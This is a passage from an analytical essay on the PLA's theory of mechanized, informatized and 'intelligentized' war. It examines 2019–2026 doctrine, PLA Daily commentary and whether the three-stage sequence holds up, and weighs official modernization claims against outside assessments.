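The documents in the table concern the form of war and the modernization of the force, and none of them is a strategic guideline. The CMC adopted a new guideline in 2019, calling it the "military strategic guideline for the new era", after Xi's name for his period in power. The 2014 version had been the guideline "in the new situation". A senior officer of the Joint Staff Department linked the new guideline to the white paper that July. The CMC has not published the text, but the available evidence suggests continuity with 2014. The main changes were in the setting. Xi had consolidated his power, the PLA had a new command structure, and Chinese leaders saw growing threats from the United States and Taiwan.

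A new basis of preparations, with "intelligentized" replacing the "informatized" used since 2004, would show that the third stage had entered national strategy. No authoritative source has confirmed such a change. PLA Daily printed a possible successor to "informatized local wars" thirteen times in 2021, often preceded by "to win", as in the older formulas, but this does not show that the CMC has adopted the phrase. A 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, edited by Xiao Tianliang, adds "multi-domain" integration to its summary of how the PLA should fight, but still begins that summary with the leading role of information.

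In November 2020 the CMC issued a trial outline on joint operations, the top document in a new system of combat regulations. 莊 and colleagues report that the outline treats joint operations as the basic form of fighting. Their summary lists intelligentization as a trend in weapons, along with greater precision, stealth and unmanned operation.

Fravel argues that a major change in strategy requires a shift in warfare and a united Party, which would explain this outcome. Xi's position was strong in 2019, but no war had yet demonstrated the importance of AI as the Gulf War had demonstrated that of precision weapons. On this view, the CMC had reason to adjust its strategy but not to rebuild it.

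The 2019 guideline was apparently still in force at the start of 2026. Xi invoked it at the Politburo session in July 2020, and it appears in GMT8 Press' *Central Military Commission Chairman Xi Jinping signs an order* (2026), a short news item from January on new regulations for the PLA's work on military theory. The continued use of the guideline's name is weak evidence that its content is unchanged, because the CMC was slow to make its last two revisions public and could have changed the basis of preparations again without saying so.

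### The third stage in autumn 2026

The regulations that Xi signed took effect in March 2026. *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) describes them as a fundamental change in how the PLA develops its theory. They cover how the work is managed and divided among institutions, as well as the content and publication of theory. But PLA authors still describe intelligentized war in somewhat different ways.

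PLA descriptions of how far intelligentization has progressed have hardly changed since 2019. *探析智能时代军事训练变革特点* (2026), an August PLA Daily article on training, says new technology is still pushing the form of war towards intelligentization. *军规先于算法* (2026), an October commentary in the same newspaper on putting military rules before algorithms, describes intelligentized war with the 2019 white paper's idiom, *chuxian duanni* ("first signs are appearing"). It adds that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command as well as technology.

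In their November article, the PLA authors 张 and 孟 argue that intelligentized war will differ from earlier wars mainly in who does the thinking. In earlier wars, reports travelled up the chain of command to a commander at the top, who judged them with help from a staff. In intelligentized war, they expect people and machines to form a joint "cognitive subject". Soldiers, drones and headquarters would each assess what they observe and share the result, so that the force could still understand the battle after losing a command post. A commander might also give the software a first intuition and receive a plan that contradicts it.

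Commanders would also choose plans differently. 张 and 孟 think a commander in a slower war could usually find the best of a few plans. When the situation changes by the second, the best plan may be out of date before anyone identifies it, so they recommend choosing a satisfactory plan based on estimates of success and cost. Suppose software puts the chance of an enemy attack at 60 per cent from the north, 30 from the east and 10 from the west. A commander who sends every reserve north will have them in the wrong place four times in ten. 张 and 孟 would have the commander divide forces with all three chances in mind and adjust as the estimates change.

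Joint cognition differs more clearly from informatized war, in which the network delivers information and people interpret it. Probability is less distinctive, because commanders weighed odds long before they had computers. The method also depends on good estimates, which 张 and 孟 would draw from records of past wars and exercises. But the PLA has fought no major war since 1979, and an enemy will try to mislead the software.

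盛, 梁 and 宋 (2026) are more concerned with such dangers. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a PLA Daily article on how combat systems become intelligentized, they warn that an enemy could corrupt the training data and that one faulty node could spread its errors through a connected force. Even the developers may be unable to explain why a system chose a particular plan. The three writers want thorough testing, human checks in the decision chain and a return to human judgement whenever the system's confidence is low.

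They also divide intelligentization, formerly the third phase of informatization, into three phases. First, armies add AI to their existing structure to improve particular tasks. Once the use of AI passes a critical point, they have to rebuild their command and organization around it. Finally, the system learns and adapts largely by itself, under rules that people set. The first phase looks much like the intelligentization described in 2004 and 2015, in which AI made an informatized force work better. In their account, the qualitative change comes in the middle phase, which suggests that an army could spend years intelligentizing before it fought in a new way.

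Their view of command differs from the one that Kania thought might attract the PLA. They would let many small units decide for themselves within common rules, because orders passed down a hierarchy arrive too slowly. Senior officers would keep control mainly by writing those rules in advance. People might move from approving each action to supervising, and eventually out of the decision loop, yet the authors also want people to keep the final say. They do not explain how someone outside the loop could overrule a machine in time.

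The PLA's standard vocabulary has changed more slowly than the language of these articles. In late November 2026 PLA Daily reported that the PLA had begun issuing a new edition of its dictionary of military terms, the *Junyu* (军语), to the whole force. According to *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* (2026), the compilers have revised more than 80 per cent of the content since the 2011 edition. They added "unmanned swarm saturation attack" and "bionic robot technology", as well as headings for the PLA's space, cyberspace and information support forces. Terms containing "joint" now cover command, firepower and support, and terms about information appear across operations, political work and logistics.

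The newspaper's report does not mention intelligentization, though the dictionary may well define it. One of the compilers, an expert at the Academy of Military Science, said the new edition meets the basic needs of future joint operations "under informatized conditions". The CMC dropped that wording from its strategy in 2014.

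## Does the three-stage sequence hold up?

PLA writers seldom present the three-stage theory as an argument. As an argument, it needs four premises: technology determines the form of war, the forms are distinct and follow one another, an army that starts late can leap ahead, and an army can complete a stage. The first two premises, about how war changes, could be true even if the PLA can't leap ahead or complete a stage.

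### Technology sets the form of war

PLA authors defend this premise in two ways, both described in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida 2022), the updated English version of 飯田's study. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University reason from weapons to ways of fighting, as Engels did. Li Minghai, at the same university, starts from the economy and argues that people in each era fight the way they produce goods, first by hand, then with machines, then with information and finally with AI.

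These arguments lead to different histories. Li Shijiang gives gunpowder its own age, while Li Minghai puts firearms in mechanized war with tanks and aircraft. Neither includes a nuclear age, although Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering counts nuclear war among the great changes, alongside mechanized and informatized war. So even if technology drives the changes, PLA authors still have to choose which technologies mark a new stage.

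Li Shijiang and colleagues also say that gunpowder made the older infantry and cavalry obsolete. But infantry survived by taking up muskets, and cavalry lasted into the twentieth century.

NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo raises a more serious objection. Fravel suggests that a country vulnerable to air strikes might have learned more from the camouflage that seemed to make precision weapons less effective than from the weapons themselves. How much a technology changes war therefore depends partly on how the other side responds.

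Politics can also keep strategy from following technology, as it did in the 1970s, when a divided Party held on to Mao's strategy. Fravel lists several other reasons for changing strategy, including a pressing threat, a rival's new war plans and new missions. He thinks the long-term effects of new technology lead only the most advanced states to change strategy, because they have the money and industry to develop it. These are objections to the claim that strategy follows technology, and the form of war could still have changed while an army ignored it.

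An article on drones in the 21 July issue of PLA Daily (2021) suggests how the theory could absorb the Kosovo objection. It treats "unmanned" and "counter-unmanned" operations as two halves of one new kind of fighting, in which the defender has the wider choice of tools, including traditional air defences. This makes the premise easier to defend but harder to test, because if a drone that gets through and a drone shot down by an old gun are both signs of the new form of war, it is hard to think of a battle that would count against it. The premise probably holds in the modest sense that new technology changes the problems armies face without settling which solutions will work.

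### Each form of war is distinct and follows the last

PLA authors disagree about whether intelligentized war is a separate form of war. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's infantry college wrote in 2018 that it had once been a subcategory of informatized war, alongside digital and networked war. In Iida's translation, they call it "the highest form of informatized warfare" but also say that it has "sublated" informatized war. They can take both sides because "sublate", a term from Hegel and Marx, means to overcome something while preserving it. Wu Minwen was more direct in a 2019 PLA Daily article titled "Intelligentization Is the Advanced Stage of Informatization". Li Dapeng reasons that AI is a kind of information technology, so intelligentized war must also be informatized war, even if AI eventually revolutionizes it.

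The civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong reject a separate intelligentized stage more firmly. In their 2020 article on how AI affects the form of war, *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, they examine each part of an informatized force. They find that AI makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper. It also encourages decentralized networks, which are more flexible and harder to destroy, and shortens the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Because each of these changes improves a force that is already informatized, they expect "informatized war based on intelligent units".

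The dispute is hard to settle because few participants define their terms. CNA (2021), an American research organization, surveyed 52 articles from Party, government and PLA outlets and found that most writers did not explicitly define intelligentized war. 王, 白 and 袁 did offer their three-part test in 2019, but they conceded that recent wars had mixed several generations of warfare.

Syria was the PLA's own example of such a mixture. In a December 2020 article translated by Pekingnology, PLA Daily described a war fought with civilian pickup trucks and stealth aircraft, homemade rockets and cruise missiles. It classed the American and Russian forces as highly informatized and moving towards intelligentization, the Syrian and Turkish armies as mechanized, and the opposition as barely mechanized. It concluded that mechanized, informatized and "primary" intelligentized warfare had overlapped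 on one battlefield.

This is a reasonable description of Syria, but it changes the meaning of "form of war". PLA theorists define the term as the character of a whole period, whereas this description assigns a form to each army. The evidence for the third form is also weak, since none of the four weapons in the example needs AI. Syria seems to show two stages coexisting and an expectation that a third will follow.

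The autumn 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh looks like a better candidate. Azerbaijan attacked Armenian air defences and ground troops with reconnaissance drones, armed drones and "suicide" drones that destroy themselves on impact. Armenia responded with its own drones, mobile anti-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. Wu Zhizhong of the Academy of Military Science called the war a textbook example of drone warfare and thought it might be another sign of the intelligentized era. His evidence included the many online videos of drones destroying tanks and artillery.

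A video of a strike can't show whether a person or software chose the target. If a pilot on the ground studied the picture, picked out the tank and fired, the pilot did all the work that intelligentization would give to software. In that case, the drone is closer to the networked gun in the earlier example. A suicide drone that searched for its own target would be stronger evidence of intelligentization, but Wu's argument does not distinguish between the two kinds of drone.

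Speed might be a better measure. A PLA Daily article of 18 May 2021 estimates how long armies took to go from observing to acting.

| War | Approximate cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost immediate |

These figures, which the article presents as a path to an age of "instant kills", fit a long acceleration within informatized war at least as well as they fit a new stage. By the article's numbers, the cycle became 24 times shorter between 1991 and 1999, well before anyone spoke of an intelligentized stage. The article attributes the near-immediate strikes of 2020 to drones that carry both the sensor and the weapon, which does not require AI either.

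PLA Daily responded to the mixture in Syria with the policy of integrated development. If mechanized, informatized and intelligentized warfare coexist, an army should pursue all three together. 王 (2024) defends this policy most carefully. He accepts that the three will coexist for a long time but argues that each still gives rise to the next. He also distinguishes the phases by people's position relative to the system. At first they are independent of it, then they work inside it, and after informatization they are above it. This separates the phases more clearly than a list of equipment would. By this standard, a war of remotely piloted drones would probably fall short of the last phase.

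Even so, one army could be in both stages at once. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science, whom Iida also cites, would give AI command of some tactical actions, such as missile defence, where people react too slowly. They would give it only part of the authority for planning campaigns and keep it in a supporting role in strategy. Under their scheme, an air-defence battery could fight an intelligentized war while the headquarters above it still fought an informatized one.

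Under integrated development, the sequence therefore still describes the order in which the technologies appeared, because AI needed computers and computers needed industry. It no longer works well for assigning wars to stages, since all three stages can be present on one battlefield. It has also stopped being a timetable for the PLA. Pekingnology concludes from the 2020 texts that it would be a mistake for the PLA to wait until informatization was complete before starting on intelligentization.

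### A latecomer can leap ahead

The PLA had already tried to work on two stages at once, which You (2004) called the "generation leap". Western armies had mechanized first, since vehicles, ships and aircraft carry the electronics. The PLA was far from mechanized but did not want to wait, so it planned to fit information technology to its existing weapons one by one and then connect them all through a network. Its late start was supposed to help, because it could learn from American experience and avoid "the blind exploration of a wrong path".

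The plan seemed risky to You, who warned that the "double construction" could end in a "double loss". Paying for two programmes would strain the economy. If the technical breakthroughs didn't come, the PLA might waste what it spent on networks and run out of money for new machines. Many soldiers also had too little education to use the equipment.

By 2020 the argument for leaping had changed. In 2004 it depended on the United States being well ahead, so that the PLA could follow a known route. Wu wrote that the PLA's technological gap was "not (that) big" this time, though he admitted that its mechanization and informatization were still insufficient. His hope depends on nobody being far ahead, which would leave the PLA without a route to follow, so a latecomer can't have both advantages in the same technology.

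Some Chinese authors have been much bolder than Wu. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the American think tank CSBA, quotes one who expects Star Wars to "become a reality", but cautions that such writings are not authoritative. In a 2019 commentary for NIDS, Masaaki Yatsuzuka still saw China as a follower of American and Russian trends. PLA Daily had itself cited American and Russian robotics plans from 2013 and 2014 as a reason for alarm. But Yatsuzuka also wrote that the PLA's reforms and technology had advanced well beyond Japan's expectations, which is some evidence that a latecomer can catch up quickly.

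The PLA has found it harder to borrow ideas than to buy equipment. Hu Jian, the exercise specialist, complained in 2019 that it had adopted some foreign theories uncritically. He cited a brigade exercise in which the attacking "red" force could not find a way to break the "blue" force's mobile defence. Blue soldiers told him that they could win even if red destroyed their command post, because units below battalion level did most of the fighting and had arranged beforehand how to support each other. The Gulf War had seemed to show the opposite, but Hu argued that a theory that works for a whole campaign may fail in a battle between brigades.

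Seven years later the PLA was still publishing similar complaints. The PLA Daily commentary of 25 November 2026 criticizes units that use intelligentized platforms with the habits of mechanized war. 张 adds that advanced equipment is only a scattered "technological ornament" if its data are not connected and the unit lacks trained people. He also rejects the idea that latecomers have an advantage, writing that anyone who falls slightly behind in the new fields will hardly get another chance to overtake.

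Zhang does not name the units or say how many there are, so his complaint is weak evidence about the whole force. Blasko, the former American attaché, describes such criticism as "the PLA talking to itself," praising units for their advances and urging everyone to keep working. An official newspaper would print some criticism of this kind even in a year when the PLA was making good progress.

Outside analysts have found related problems, however. SWP (2025), a German research institute, concludes that Xi's centralization of power and his insistence on Party discipline conflict with the "mission command" that PLA doctrine requires, in which a superior sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it. SWP also expects the PLA to fall short of real joint operations until a new generation of commanders takes over, a change that takes much longer than replacing drones.

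The PLA responds by treating AI as a way to improve what it already has. Wang Li, at a state-owned defence electronics company, argued in 2017 that intelligent control would get the most out of mechanized and informatized weapons. 张 also recommends connecting the data, training people who understand both algorithms and tactics, and testing the equipment in realistic exercises. These remedies are sensible, but connecting the data is itself informatization. 张's advice therefore implies that the PLA can't skip that stage, though it may be able to move through it faster than others did.

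### A stage can be completed

Since 1997 the PLA has had a three-step timetable for modernization, which its leaders have revised several times. The steps are dates and do not correspond to the three forms of war. The table is based on *China's 2027 Goal Marks the PLA's Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization* (Hart, Glaser and Funaiole, 2021).

| Year | What the leadership set or changed |
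|---|---|
| 1997 | By 2010, a smaller force with weapons for high-technology conditions; by 2020, a marked rise in quality; by mid-century, full modernization |
| 2006 | The mid-century goal becomes an informatized army that can win informatized wars |
| 2012 | By 2020, mechanization basically complete and major progress in informatization |
| 2017 | 2020 goals kept; modernization basically complete by 2035; a "world-class military" by mid-century |
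| 2020 | A new goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary |

The 2006 revision gave the PLA until about 2050 to achieve informatization. Xi called for intelligentization in 2017, more than thirty years before that date.

Mechanization is the only one of the three stages that the PLA has had time to finish, and official statements about its progress conflict. On 1 August 2017 Xi said that the PLA "has basically completed mechanization", according to Xinhua's *Xi delivers important speech at rally marking PLA's 90th anniversary* (2017). Less than three months later he told the Party Congress that the PLA should reach that same goal by 2020. The July 2019 white paper said that the PLA had "yet to complete the task of mechanization". On 26 November 2020 defence ministry spokesman Ren Guoqiang declared mechanization "basically" achieved.

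Some of these statements are compatible, since an army that has "basically" finished may still have work to do. But that doesn't explain why Xi set a target for 2020 that he had already described as met. His August speech marked an anniversary, and he may have overstated the army's progress for the occasion.

The PLA has never said publicly what it means by mechanization or informatization, according to Defense One's *China's Army May Miss Some of Its Modernization Goals* (2019), so there is no published standard against which to judge its progress. The ground forces then had about 5,800 main battle tanks, of which only around 60 per cent were relatively modern designs and about 2,000 derived from a copy of the Soviet T-54. Only about 20 of the roughly 50 heavy and medium brigades had the latest infantry fighting vehicles. Defense One thought it highly unlikely that the army could replace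 its older vehicles by the 2020 deadline, and expected that, at best, a bare majority of its armoured vehicles, artillery and air defences would be modern by then. The navy and air force were much further ahead.

According to *国防部首次证实* (郭, 2020), a Global Times report, Ren said that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made major progress in informatization. His wording repeats the 2020 target almost exactly, and he gave no figures in the reported remarks. Eighteen days earlier, Wu had called the PLA's mechanization insufficient.

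The air force's goal was easier to measure. *外界关注解放军2020* (石, 武 and 马, 2020) reports that it aimed to build a force by 2020 with third-generation equipment as the "main body" and fourth-generation equipment, such as the J-20 stealth fighter, as the "backbone". One air force expert concluded from the aircraft flown in the 2019 National Day parade that it had basically become a strategic air force. Another defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, later used the same formula for the whole PLA (Global Times, *这表明解放军能应对任何挑战*). He said that between 2016 and 2020 the PLA had scrapped its first-generation equipment, reduced its second-generation equipment and bought third and later generations in quantity.

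This formula is more informative than "basically", but it sets no percentages. If "main body" means more than half, the 2019 tank fleet would already have met the standard with some 2,000 obsolete tanks still in service. An army can also raise the modern share without buying anything, by scrapping old equipment or cutting units. Heritage Foundation's *Chinese Party Sets Bold Military Goal* similarly argues that the PLA could speed up informatization only with large cuts, much more money or a change in what counts as an "informationized" unit. Heritage reads the 2027 goal as a deadline for full mechanization and informatization. Hart and colleagues more convincingly call it a new short-term marker, since the leadership kept its goals for 2035 and mid-century.

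The PLA can therefore complete a step in its timetable whenever its leaders judge that it has met the target. Completing a stage in the theory's sense is harder, because the later stages keep requiring further work on the earlier ones. In his article, published the same day as Ren's declaration, Xu Qiliang called on the PLA to pursue "highly developed mechanization" as part of intelligentization.
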